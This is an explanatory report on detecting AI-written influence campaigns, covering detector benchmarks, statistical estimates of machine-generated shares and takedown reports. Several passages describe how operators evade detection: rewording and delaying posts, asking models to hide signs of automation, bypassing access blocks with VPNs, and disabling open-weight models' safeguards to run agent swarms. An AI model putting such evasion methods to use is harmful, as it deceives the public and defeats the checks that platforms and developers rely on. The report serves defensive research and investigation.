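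The detectors scored every channel by how much it had in common with others. The table shows their AUROC when a campaign left the trace they looked for and when it avoided or reduced that trace:

| What the detector compares | Trace present | Trace avoided or reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 when channels copied one text | 0.36–0.53 when each channel reworded it |
| Posting time | 0.95–0.97 when channels posted within five minutes | 0.42–0.54 when they spread posts over six hours |
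| Links | 1.00 when posts shared a link | No useful signal without a link |
| Meaning | 1.00 with four campaign posts a day | 0.87–0.94 with one vaguer post a day |

Schroeder and colleagues' prediction was right for the first three detectors. Rewording posts, delaying them and dropping links took an operator almost no effort, and made these detectors no better than chance.

A detector that compares the meaning of posts was much harder to evade. It uses a neural network that assigns similar lists of numbers to posts with similar meanings, even if one is in English and the other in Russian. It found every campaign that posted its message four times a day, regardless of wording, language or timing. This supports the second premise of the argument from correlation, because channels that repeat a message must keep some of its meaning.

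The operator avoided detection best by pushing claims less often. In the quiet campaigns, each channel posted one vague claim a day, such as a rumour that a humanitarian corridor would soon open. The AUROC remained high, but of the ten channels the detector ranked most suspicious, an average of at most one belonged to the campaign. The campaign channels resembled one another more than most honest channels did, but no more than the most similar honest channels did.

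Lowering the threshold enough to catch eight of the ten channels in the harder quiet campaign would also flag 16.6% of the 195 honest channels, or about 32 false alarms. The rate varied by political group. The detector flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran, 16% of pro-Russian channels, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. Some of these groups were small, so the figures are uncertain. The likely cause is that some channels relay the same sources, which makes them look like a campaign.

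Antonakaki and Ioannidis ran a second test in a simulation of the same Telegram channels, where a language model also wrote the posts of most of the ordinary channels. All five detectors failed, including the one that compares meaning. The ordinary channels in the simulation scored about 40 times higher for similarity of meaning than the real ones, so a campaign no longer stood out. One model wrote for every simulated channel, whereas real users would use a variety of tools. But if many people let a few popular models write their posts, honest participants' posts may become more alike, which would make coordination harder to detect.

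In the simulation, when ordinary channels followed the campaign's channels, 10–15 of them began to repeat its message in their own posts, and the detector flagged many of these as members. Any detector based on similarity has this problem, and it grows as a campaign persuades more people, because more honest accounts then resemble it.

### How common crude copying remains

Operators can easily evade the older tests, but many still don't. Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026), in *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, examined every post that X classified as Japanese between May 2024 and March 2026. Among the accounts that wrote mainly in Chinese, they looked for wordings that more than three accounts had posted and that at least one account had posted more than three times. They counted an account as coordinated if such wordings made up at least half of its posts. They found 734,173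 coordinated accounts, which had published about 495 million posts.

Some of these accounts varied their text, but only slightly. After the researchers removed emoji, spaces, links and similar decoration, the most common wording accounted for 65.6 million posts, of which only 2,327 had matched exactly before. A few lines of code can detect this kind of variation, but detecting a paraphrase requires a model that compares meaning.

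The accounts typically posted for less than two days, and X had suspended 97% of them by the time the researchers checked, compared with 22% of a sample of other Chinese-language accounts. In a single month, 63.0% of Chinese-language accounts and 10.7% of Japanese-language accounts met the same criterion, so not every large population contains this much repetition.

Only 0.038% of these accounts' posts made political claims, and many of the others offered ways to make money or repeated empty phrases. When these accounts started large discussions, most of the reactions came from other coordinated accounts. The operators may have been trying to inflate engagement figures, which doesn't require persuading anyone and so gives them little reason to write convincing posts.

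These numbers show that crude copying was still widespread in 2026, but they do not establish that sophisticated coordination was rare. Ichikawa and colleagues note that their method would miss accounts that vary their phrasing, with or without AI. Elmas and colleagues likewise searched for groups that shared words, links and images. Both counts would omit a swarm of accounts that paraphrased its message and posted it once a day, however many such swarms were on the platform.

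## Estimating the machine-generated share of a discussion

Counting the machine-generated texts or accounts that a search finds gives only a minimum for the machine share. Statisticians can also estimate the share directly, without identifying individual machine accounts. Epidemiologists similarly estimate how common a disease is from a test that often misdiagnoses individual patients.

Suppose a detector flags 60% of machine-written comments and 40% of human ones. If a tenth of all comments are machine-written, a flagged comment has only a 14% chance of being one of them, so the detector is little help in judging any one comment. But out of 100,000 comments, it should flag 40,000, give or take about 300, if people wrote them all, and about 42,000 if a model wrote a tenth of them. That difference is far too large to be due to chance. Mistakes about individual comments average out over a large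 collection, as long as the analyst knows how often the detector makes them.

### Correcting the flagged rate

Write α for the machine share and f for the fraction of texts that a detector flags. With TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates,

f = (1 − α) × FPR + α × TPR

and solving for α gives

α = (f − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests, can estimate the machine-generated share of a discussion from the share a detector flags. It subtracts the detector's false positive rate from the flagged share, then divides the result by the detection rate minus the false positive rate. If a detector flags 3% of a discussion, catches 80% of machine texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, the estimated machine share is 2/79, or 2.5%. If the false positive rate is really 2.5%, the estimated share is 0.6%.

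Collecting more texts does not help decide between these two answers. With a million texts, chance variation in the flagged rate moves the estimate by only about 0.04 percentage points. But each percentage point of error in the assumed false positive rate moves it by about 1.3 points, however many texts there are. An analyst who knows only that the false positive rate is between 0.5% and 2.5% can conclude only that the share is between 0.6% and 3.1%. If the false positive rate could be as high as 3%, the share could be zero.

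A detector's false positive rate on a benchmark can differ greatly from its rate on other text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set an open-weight version of the Pangram detector to flag 1% of human texts in a benchmark. They then ran it on web pages from before 2022, when language models had written very little of the web. It flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. The false positives clustered on particular websites, which suggests that the detector was reacting to page templates.

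The estimate can also be too low. The detector in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) had a false positive rate of 1.70% on Reddit test data, but it flagged only about 1.3% of Reddit texts from the eleven months before ChatGPT. With those figures, the formula gives a negative share. The false positive rate may also depend on who is writing. In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), a detector flagged 1.9% of Reddit posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of general Reddit posts. An error of a few tenths of a percentage point hardly matters if the machine share is 20%, but it can account for the whole estimate if the share is 0.5%.

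The best remedy is to measure the false positive rate on older texts from the same source, as Visokay and colleagues did. They also ran the commercial detector Pangram 4 on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that the open version had flagged, so the open version's flags were almost certainly errors and not early machine text. For texts of this kind, a strong detector can lower the floor to a few hundredths of a percentage point. However, the pages all had at least 500 characters, and the study excludes individual social media posts.

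An error in the true positive rate multiplies the estimate by some factor rather than adding a fixed amount to it. On a benchmark of non-English texts, the open detector caught 36% of the machine-written ones and Pangram 4 caught 71%. Visokay and colleagues used the 36% figure to estimate that 17% of non-English pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The benchmark's machine-written texts came from models of about 2023. If the detector catches twice as large a share of today's machine-written pages, the estimate should be about half as large.

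Without a correction, the estimate can depend mostly on the choice of threshold. Pew Research Center ran the same open detector on English-language pages from the same web archive and reported an uncorrected flagged rate of 9.35% for .com pages in early 2026. Visokay and colleagues estimated 29.5% for .com pages in August. Growth in machine text over the intervening months explains some of the gap. Pew also seems to have used a stricter threshold, because it flagged only about 1% of .com pages from 2021, and a stricter threshold misses more machine text.

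### Estimating the share from word frequencies

An analyst can also skip the detector and compare the discussion's vocabulary with that of people and models. This approach treats the discussion as a mixture,

(1 − α)P + αQ

where P is the distribution of human texts and Q is the distribution of machine texts. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, used it to measure how much of the peer reviewing at AI conferences was machine-written. The method has six steps:

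1. Collect human reviews from before ChatGPT.
2. Give a language model the conference's instructions to reviewers, along with the papers, and have it write its own reviews.
3. For each adjective t, compute the fraction of human sentences that contain it, p(t), and the fraction of machine sentences that do, q(t).
4. Compute the probability of each sentence x in the new reviews, treating adjectives as independent. For human writing, this is P(x) = ∏ p(t) × ∏ (1 − p(t)), where the first product runs over the adjectives in the sentence and the second over all the others. Q(x) uses q(t) in the same way.
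5. Find the α that makes the new reviews most probable, by maximising Σ log((1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)) over all their sentences.
6. Check the method on mixtures of human and machine reviews whose true share is known.

For example, suppose "meticulous" appears in 0.1% of human sentences, 3.5% of machine sentences, and 0.44% of the sentences in a new collection. The machine share is then (0.44 − 0.1)/(3.5 − 0.1), or 10%. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction with the word as the detector. The full method combines evidence from all the adjectives and gives more weight to those that best distinguish human from machine text.

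In the sixth step, the estimates came within 2.4 percentage points of the true share. Three older detectors that judged texts one at a time, including DetectGPT, gave almost the same estimate whatever the true share was. Their true and false positive rates on this material must have been nearly equal, so no correction can recover the share from their results.

Liang and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT had written or substantially modified 10.6% of the sentences in reviews for a 2024 conference and 16.9% of those for a 2023 conference. They found no significant evidence of its use in reviews for the *Nature* family of journals. The estimated share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline.

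*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026) extends the method to consumer complaints, job advertisements, and press releases from companies and the United Nations. The complaints are probably the closest to public comments, since members of the public write them to an official body. The validation error for the company press releases was below 3.3 percentage points. An error that large is tolerable when the share is 17%, but too large to distinguish a discussion with no machine participation from one with 2%.

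The method also depends on choosing the right human baseline. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, applied it to computer science abstracts from 2020 to 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT. It attributed 13.1% of the review papers and 1.9% of the other papers to language models, apparently because reviews use more of the words that are common in model output. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) therefore fits a separate baseline for each country and academic field, and runs the method on papers from 2021 as a placebo test, where the estimate should be zero.

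Elazar and Antoniak subtracted the false signal with the Rogan–Gladen formula, assuming it stayed constant in later years. Their corrected estimates for 2025 were 28.2% of review papers and 18.9% of others. Pangram, which had no false positives on the older papers, flagged 43.3% and 23.3%. The estimates may differ partly because the methods count different things. When the researchers gave Pangram the full text of 430 papers whose abstracts it had flagged, it flagged only 57.9%.

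### What remains unknown without trusted samples

The mixture model determines α only if the analyst knows both P and Q. Let M be the distribution of texts in the discussion, which anyone can measure by collecting enough of them. For any feature A, such as a spelling mistake, human texts contribute (1 − α)P(A) to its frequency and machine texts contribute αQ(A). Neither contribution can exceed the total, M(A), so

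1 − M(A)/P(A) ≤ α ≤ M(A)/Q(A)

A lower bound on the machine-generated share requires only a sample of human writing. If 10% of human comments contain a spelling mistake but only 9% of the discussion's comments do, machines wrote at least a tenth of the discussion. The human sample alone gives no upper bound, because an unknown model might write exactly as people do, including their spelling mistakes.

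An upper bound on the machine-written share requires only a sample of machine writing. If the operator's model opens 20% of its comments with a compliment and only 1% of the discussion's comments start that way, machines wrote at most 5% of the discussion's comments. The share could still be zero, since people may open with compliments too. Without a sample of machine or human writing, every share from 0% to 100% is consistent with the data.

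In practice, analysts estimate P from old human texts and Q from text they generate by prompting well-known models. Either estimate can be wrong. People may pick up habits from the model output they read every day. If human writers began to use "meticulous" in 0.2% of their sentences instead of 0.1%, the one-word method would give a machine share of 3% in a discussion with no machine-generated text. Texts from before 2022 cannot show this change, and newer texts are reliable only if somebody knows that people wrote them. The population of writers can also change, for example when a forum attracts more people writing in a second language.

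The analyst's examples of machine text fail as a substitute for Q when an operator uses a private model or trains one to imitate the forum's members. An estimate of α counts machine texts only to the extent that they resemble those examples. If half of the machine texts come from a model whose output the method cannot distinguish from human writing, the estimate will be about half the true share.

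Statistical models cannot remove this ambiguity. Visokay and colleagues allowed their detectors' error rates to change once, at the start of 2022, but they note that the data cannot distinguish a change in the true positive rate from a change in the machine share. They could separate the two only with a prior assumption about how much the rate might have changed, so their interval for August 2026, 22.9% to 24.4%, is no more reliable than that assumption.

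Even a correct estimate of the machine-generated share does not measure deception, because the share includes letters that honest citizens generated with a model as well as text from invented personas. A text that a person drafted and a model polished comes from neither P nor Q, so the estimate also depends on whether the analyst counts such texts as machine-generated. As ordinary people use models more, that choice may affect the estimate more than a hidden operator would.

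### Estimates for forums and public comments

La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, ran Fast-DetectGPT on comments from 51 Reddit forums, posted between January 2022 and December 2024. They kept only comments of at least 250 tokens, 9.0 million out of 38.1 million, and counted a comment as machine-written if the detector gave it a probability of at least 99%. Political discussion appeared to contain little machine text. The monthly rate never exceeded 1.28% in r/politics, but peaked at 6.33% in r/askscience and 8.46% in r/teenagers.

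La Cava and colleagues call these figures very conservative, since such a strict threshold must miss many machine-written comments. But the figures are uncorrected flagged rates, and false positives raise them. The 1.28% rate in r/politics is no higher than the false positive rates of other detectors on Reddit. The researchers also describe the rate in r/teenagers as high in every period they analysed, which they attribute to early adoption. But their data begin eleven months before ChatGPT's release. If the rate was already high then, it is more likely that the detector misclassified teenagers' writing.

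*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) avoids some of these problems by comparing changes in detector scores. To test whether machine-written posts were hiding a loss of human ones in 26 advice communities, Ibrahim and Zaki scored 274,411 posts and 223,775 comments from Reddit, some from before ChatGPT and some from 2024 and 2025. They then compared the change in the average score in the advice communities with the change in 90 hobby communities. A detector's bias cancels out in this comparison if it stays the same over time.

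The share of machine-written posts rose by 2–3 percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby communities, depending on which of four language models Ibrahim and Zaki used to convert detector scores into shares. Comments showed no extra rise. However, Fast-DetectGPT could not reliably separate machine-written comments from human ones, so they added Binoculars as a second detector.

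The method measures only a difference between the two groups, so if the machine share had grown by 20 points in both, the result would have been zero. Ibrahim and Zaki also note that a change in who writes in only one group would not cancel out. Their design suits questions about whether one kind of forum has a bigger problem than another, such as whether a debate that an operator has reason to target has a larger machine share than similar debates that nobody would pay to influence.

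Some published shares are assumed rather than estimated. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) ranks political comments by a detector's score of how human they seem and treats the lowest 30% as written with a model's help. This lets the researchers compare the two groups of comments, but the share would be 30% even if nobody had used a model.

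*AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* reports a small test on public comments. The Technology Policy Institute, the think tank behind the article, ran Pangram on all 144 comments in two proceedings of the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator. (Claude wrote the article, according to a disclosure in it.) Pangram found some sign of AI in 13 comments, two of which it classified as fully AI-generated. It also scored overlapping passages separately and flagged 3% of them. The machine share was therefore 1.4%, 3% or 9%, depending on whether one counts fully generated comments, passages or comments with any AI text.

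A filing by the satellite company Embratel shows how the three figures can differ. Pangram gave low scores to the sections on the company's background and foreign ownership, and much higher scores to several later sections with more routine proposals. The institute interprets this to mean that lawyers wrote the substance and used a model for the formulaic parts.

The small sample also makes the estimate uncertain. Even if Pangram made no mistakes, two fully generated comments out of 144 would be consistent with a long-run share anywhere from 0.2% to 4.9%. Most of the comments came from companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations, so the result is weak evidence about the mass campaigns that worry officials most.

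### When machine accounts are rare

An operator may control only a tiny share of the accounts in a discussion. If machines run 100 out of a million accounts, their share is 0.01%, and an uncertainty of even a tenth of a percentage point in the false positive rate makes that share indistinguishable from zero. Looking at the most extreme scores, which very few people reach, is a better approach, and the theory of *sparse mixtures* describes how well it can work.

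In the simplest version, each account gets one score. Human scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and machine scores follow the same curve shifted upwards by μ. The investigator wants to know whether there are any machines among n accounts. Ingster, and later Donoho and Jin, found how large μ has to be, and Cai and Wu (2018), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, extended the result to many other distributions. To state it, write the machine share as n^(−β) and the shift as μ = √(2r log n), with natural logarithms. When n is very large, reliable detection is possible if r is above

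r\* = β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4

r\* = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1

and impossible if r is below it. With 100 machines among a million accounts, β is 2/3 and r\* is 1/6, so μ must be at least √(2 × 1/6 × 13.8), or about 2.15 standard deviations. The table gives the required shift for other numbers of machines, along with how many people and machines would score above that level.

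| Machines among 1,000,000 accounts | Smallest detectable shift (μ) | People scoring above μ | Machines scoring above μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.11 | about 930 | 5 |
| 30 | 2.65 | about 4,000 | 15 |
| 100 | 2.15 | about 16,000 | 50 |
| 300 | 1.55 | about 60,000 | 150 |

Detecting that machines are present is far easier than identifying which accounts are machines. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (Kotekal, 2021) also draws this distinction. With 100 machines at the boundary, an investigator who accused everyone scoring above 2.15 would accuse about 320 people for every machine.

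A million accounts are also too few for the boundary to be sharp. At a shift of exactly 2.15, the false alarm and miss probabilities of the best possible test add up to at least 0.35. Detection becomes practical at a somewhat larger shift. At a shift of 3, about ten accounts should score above 4.5, seven of them machines, whereas a million people with no machines among them would produce about three such scores.

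The investigator doesn't need to know in advance how many machines there are or how far their scores are shifted. Donoho and Jin's *higher criticism* test first converts each score into a p-value, with the human bell curve as the null model. For every cut-off u between 0 and 1, it compares the number of p-values below u with the expected number, nu, and takes the largest discrepancy:

HC = max over u of |(number of p-values ≤ u) − nu| / √(nu(1 − u))

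For very large n, this test succeeds whenever detection is possible at all in the bell-curve model.

Combining evidence from many posts can produce the required shift. If a machine-written post scores 0.3 standard deviations above a human post on average, and posts are independent, then the average score of 50 machine-written posts is 2.1 standard deviations above the human mean, measured in standard deviations of that 50-post average. Cai and Wu show that when the shift varies between accounts, the largest shifts determine whether detection is possible, as long as they occur in a fixed fraction of the machine accounts. Making only some of the personas more convincing would therefore not protect the operator much.

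However, the theory assumes that the investigator knows the human distribution exactly, including its extreme tail. In the example with a shift of 3, the evidence is that ten accounts scored above 4.5 when the bell curve predicted three. If ten people in a million naturally write that strangely, the same count would appear in a discussion with no machines. Checking the tail would take several million accounts known to be human and drawn from the same population. Real populations include people who post only slogans, translate everything they write, or dictate to a chatbot, so there is little reason to expect scores to follow a bell curve that far out. An unknown false positive rate therefore sets a floor here, as it does for ordinary estimates.

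### Why estimates of Twitter's bot share disagree

Researchers spent years estimating how much of Twitter was automated, and their results show what happens when these problems go uncorrected. Ferrara (2022), in *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization*, collected the main estimates:

| What the researchers counted | Estimated automated share |
|---|---|
| Active English-language accounts, 2015–16 | 9–15% |
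| Accounts discussing the 2016 US election | 14.4% |
| Accounts spreading the "MacronLeaks" campaign in France, 2017 | 18% |
| Accounts discussing the 2018 US midterm elections | 21.1% |
| Tweets about the 2017 Catalan referendum | 23.6% |
| Tweeted links to popular websites, 2017 | 66% |

Some of these figures differ because they measure different things. In the midterm discussion, the accounts that researchers classified as bots were 21.1% of the total but wrote 30.6% of the tweets, because they posted about 1.7 times as much as human accounts on average. The automated share is especially high for links to popular websites, since many simple automated accounts exist to share links. The accounts that discuss a political campaign also differ from those on the platform as a whole.

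The first estimate, by Varol and colleagues, is the most general, but it too covers a selected population. They took accounts from a stream of about 10% of public tweets over three months and kept those that had posted at least 200 tweets in total and 90 in that period. About 14 million accounts qualified. This threshold excluded accounts that only read or follow others, as well as those that post about once a month, which are less likely to be automated than accounts that post every day.

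The range of 9–15% reflects the choice of training data. Varol and colleagues trained several versions of their detector on different mixtures of simple and sophisticated bots. For each version, they chose the threshold that best separated bots from humans and counted the accounts that scored above it. The range does not account for the detector's errors. Their first version agreed with the volunteers' labels on 86% of accounts, after weighting to match the population. A detector that called every account human would have been right 85–91% of the time if 9–15% of accounts were bots.

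Varol and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 15% and a false negative rate of 11% on their labelled accounts. With those rates, the Rogan–Gladen correction turns a flagged share of 15% into an estimate of zero bots, and a flagged share of 9% into a negative estimate. The correction probably lowers the estimate too much, because the volunteers labelled equal numbers of accounts from every part of the score range. That gives ambiguous accounts more weight than they have on Twitter, where most people score low. But the actual false positive rate could have been anything from a few percent upwards, and the estimate depends almost entirely on it.

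Ferrara averages the published estimates to get a spam share of about 12.5% of accounts, plus or minus 2 points, and argues that the result is robust because the estimates are consistent and the detectors are 80–90% accurate, but neither reason is convincing. If Twitter had no bots, a detector that wrongly flagged 12% of users would be 88% accurate and would still report a share of 12%. Several of the studies come from overlapping teams that used related detectors, so their estimates could easily agree because they share the same false positives. The average also combines studies of active accounts, election debates and a disinformation campaign, so it doesn't describe any actual population.

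## What takedown reports can and cannot show

An estimate of the machine share does not show who is behind the machine-written texts. The best public evidence of who is responsible comes from *takedown reports*, in which a platform or an AI company describes an operation it found and removed. A platform sees accounts, devices and posts, usually once the posts are circulating. An AI company sees what operators ask its model to do, often while they are still planning. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that the company can no longer see an operation once it goes live.

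Anthropic and OpenAI rate the reach of operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. Category One means content stayed within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure. The scale does not measure whether anybody changed their mind.

### The main disclosures of 2026

Anthropic's report, published in September, describes nine influence operations that used its Claude models:

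| Operator | What the operator produced or ran | How Anthropic found it | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian actor in the Central African Republic | Daily material for a radio station | Tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group | Four |
| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | About 70 fake news sites and over 320 X accounts | Regional investigation; near-identical articles | Two |
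| BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company | About 1,000 fake X accounts aimed at Malaysia | Internal detection | Two |
| Four people supplying Russian state media | Articles and broadcast copy | Internal detection | Not rated |
| People at three Iranian propaganda institutions | Campaign plans, personas and posts | Internal investigation | Three |
| One person in Bangladesh | At least 300 invented news stories | Internal investigation | Three |
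| People linked to the MEK, an Iranian opposition group | Impersonation of an activist, Instagram networks | Internal investigation | Two |
| One person in Kenya | Political tweets in batches of 50 | Tip from OpenAI | One |
| Actor linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 social media accounts and a copied human rights group | Internal investigation | Three |

Most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement. The material reached the most people when state media carried it, because those outlets already had audiences.

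In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation that ran a fake research body in Latin America, the Social Research Center, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Its local staff apparently did not know who they were working for. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of what the centre published seems to have been the staff's own research, which even a perfect detector of machine-generated text would not have flagged.

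OpenAI put the Russian operation in Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The rating seems to rest on one chain of events, described in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The operators said they had impersonated a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine. The events featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet covered one of them, and a Polish outlet then reported on it. In response, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera.

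The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 of these articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies.

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), from August, gives account counts for twelve networks on Facebook and Instagram. Of about 1,700 accounts in total, 1,259 belonged to a single Israeli network that apparently worked for several clients. That network used AI to mass-produce comments that boosted its main accounts. Meta identified generative AI in every network it described, though in some cases this was only a profile photo. The Israeli network's Instagram accounts had about 248,000 followers, while one Russian network had about 200 on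 each platform. These counts don't measure how many people the networks reached, because a follower may never see a post and may not be a person.

X made a much larger claim the same month, announcing that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, roughly 200 of which had posted against American AI data centres. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* points out that X gave no details about the operators, their ties to China, the posts' reach or what the other accounts were doing. The evidence X released supports, at most, a claim about the 200 accounts that posted against data centres. The total of 200,000 is plausible, since Ichikawa and colleagues had found even more coordinated Chinese-language accounts on X. But those accounts rarely posted about politics, so most of X's bot farm may have been commercial spam.

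### What gave the operations away

The most revealing evidence came from the operators' own work reports. The Russians in OpenAI's October report used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that this helped get them caught. The operators of another campaign, probably Chinese, also asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026). That campaign generated comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. Nobody has shown whether its operators were the ones X found in August.

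Some operators who tried to avoid detection still revealed who they were or what they were doing. Anthropic blocks access to Claude from Iran, so the Iranian propagandists connected through VPNs and verified their accounts with foreign phone numbers. They then told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were. The operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid detection but named his program "fake_news_3.py".

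Such logs are good evidence of what operators intended but weaker evidence of what they achieved, because people who report to a boss or a client have a reason to exaggerate. OpenAI found that the Russians had claimed credit for some events they did not cause. The dashboards of the operation in Malaysia showed millions of views and likes for one official's account, but Anthropic could not verify those figures.

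Technical traces helped investigators connect assets that looked separate. LKM's 70 news sites all ran on the same hosting set-up, which tied them to one operator. Public location labels on social media accounts also contradicted some invented identities. Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) describes "Ervin B. Hoskins", a supposed American freelance writer used by the Iranian operation. X's label showed that his account connected through an Android app in West Asia, and Instagram's placed him in Iran. These labels gave anyone who checked them good reason for suspicion, but the operation still placed articles for about 15 months.

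Other discoveries began with a tip. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. Meta then used OpenAI's information to find the institute's network on its platforms. OpenAI had started from AI-generated social media posts that led it to the institute's website, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. OpenAI's models did not write the articles on that site, and some were real academic work copied under the wrong author's name.

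The wording of posts helped expose operations mostly when operators repeated themselves. Anthropic noticed LKM's sites when they published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes, and one of Meta's networks posted identical messages from different accounts in quick succession. Such repetition is a sign of coordination rather than machine writing. Neither company reports finding an operation because its prose looked machine-written. Some operators had guarded against this by asking Claude to remove the usual marks of automated text. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* recounts that the Burke operators told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clue that they were Russian.

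### When operators run their own models

In September 2026 the New York Times reported on campaigns that bypassed the AI companies' own services. Groups in Iran, China and Israel had downloaded Chinese open-weight models and used them to build *agents*, programs that operate software and complete tasks on their own. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026) relies largely on unnamed US officials and security researchers for this account. They said hundreds of agents opened fake accounts, filled them with posts and coordinated the messages with very little human involvement. In most cases the operators had turned off the models' safeguards. The sources traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to states and the two Israeli ones to private companies, and described all of them as crude.

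This is the closest thing yet to the autonomous swarms for which Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues had found no clear evidence, but the details are less conclusive. The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans, tagged journalists and politicians, spread anti-Republican memes and had nearly 80,000 followers. Meta removed a network that closely fits this description, with 79,400 followers on Instagram. Meta reports that the operators used AI for some of the content but does not mention agents, so if this is the same campaign, the report does not confirm that agents were involved. The network had only 35 accounts, few enough for one person to manage by hand.

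IntelEye, one of the Israeli companies, acknowledges using agents but disputes the purpose of its campaign. A US official said that its agents created thousands of accounts, which posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before a national election. In a reply included in *NYT*, the Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, a co-founder said that IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents built on a DeepSeek model to research how people could misuse such models. He said that only about 1,000 of the accounts worked and that the agents had little success in boosting engagement.

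When an operator runs a model on their own machine, no company receives the prompts. Investigators lose the plans, internal reports and careless remarks that identified several operators in 2026, as well as the chance to step in before the first post appears. No company can ban the operator's account or tip off a platform, and the operator can remove the model's tendency to refuse. Claude, for instance, refused when the Russian operator in the Central African Republic asked it to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them.

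Some operators already use local models for part of their work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a Chinese effort that OpenAI calls "Cyber Special Operations". It involved hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run AI models, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Details Chinese State-Linked AI Operation Targeting Dissidents and Foreign Officials*. OpenAI could observe the effort because somebody uploaded status reports to ChatGPT for editing. If that person had edited the reports with a local model, OpenAI's logs would not have contained them.

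Platforms keep their own evidence whatever model an operator uses, because the agents need accounts, phone numbers and network connections and have to post at particular times. Nine out of ten accounts that IntelEye bought did not work. If platform defences were the reason, those defences still impose a real cost on operators. A general move to open-weight models would therefore reduce Meta's evidence much less than Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

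### How selection shapes the reports

A takedown report covers only detected operations, so it cannot show how many went undetected. Meta concludes from its August cases that behavioural detection remains effective against operations that use AI, because it found these networks through behaviour, technical indicators and links between accounts. But a network that hid those signs well would be missing from the sample, so the cases are consistent with Meta having caught 90% of all operations or only 10%.

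Companies choose which of their discoveries to publish. Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable and novel ones, not as typical misuse. So the share of these cases that used personas, sold services to clients or reached Category Three is not a reliable estimate of the share among all influence operations, or even among those Anthropic found.

Meta has traced 53 networks to Russia, 41 to Iran and 14 to China since it began reporting. These totals may reflect how many operations each country runs, but they also depend on where Meta's investigators look and how carefully the operators hide.

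A lack of detections is just as ambiguous. In late January 2026, Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign known for imitation news sites, disappeared from Meta's platforms for more than a month. It came back in March with the same tactics, so it had probably paused. If it had never come back, outsiders could not have told whether the operators had stopped or had learned to hide.

### Estimating how many operations nobody found

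Ecologists have a method for counting animals they cannot see. They catch some fish in a lake, mark and release them, and then check what fraction of a second catch carries marks. This *capture–recapture* method also works with two lists of operations. Suppose one investigator finds 60 operations, another finds 40, and 24 are on both lists. The second investigator has found 24 of the first one's 60, or 40%. If the second investigator also found 40% of all operations, those 40 finds imply a total of 100:

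N = n₁n₂/m = (60 × 40)/24 = 100

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of operations on both. Together the lists contain 76 different operations, so an estimated 24 remain undiscovered. The estimated total has a standard error of about 10 from chance alone.

The calculation assumes that an operation on the first list is no easier for the second investigator to find than any other. Skilled operators break this assumption. Suppose there are another 100 operations so well hidden that neither investigator could find them. The two lists stay the same, so the estimate is still 100, but the true number is 200.

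The estimate is also too low if skilled operators are merely harder to find. Suppose 60 operations are crude and 120 are skilled. The first investigator finds 80% of the crude ones and the second finds 48%, and each finds 10% of the skilled ones. On average, their lists will contain 60 and about 41 operations, with about 24 in common. That gives an estimate of about 101 when the true number is 180.

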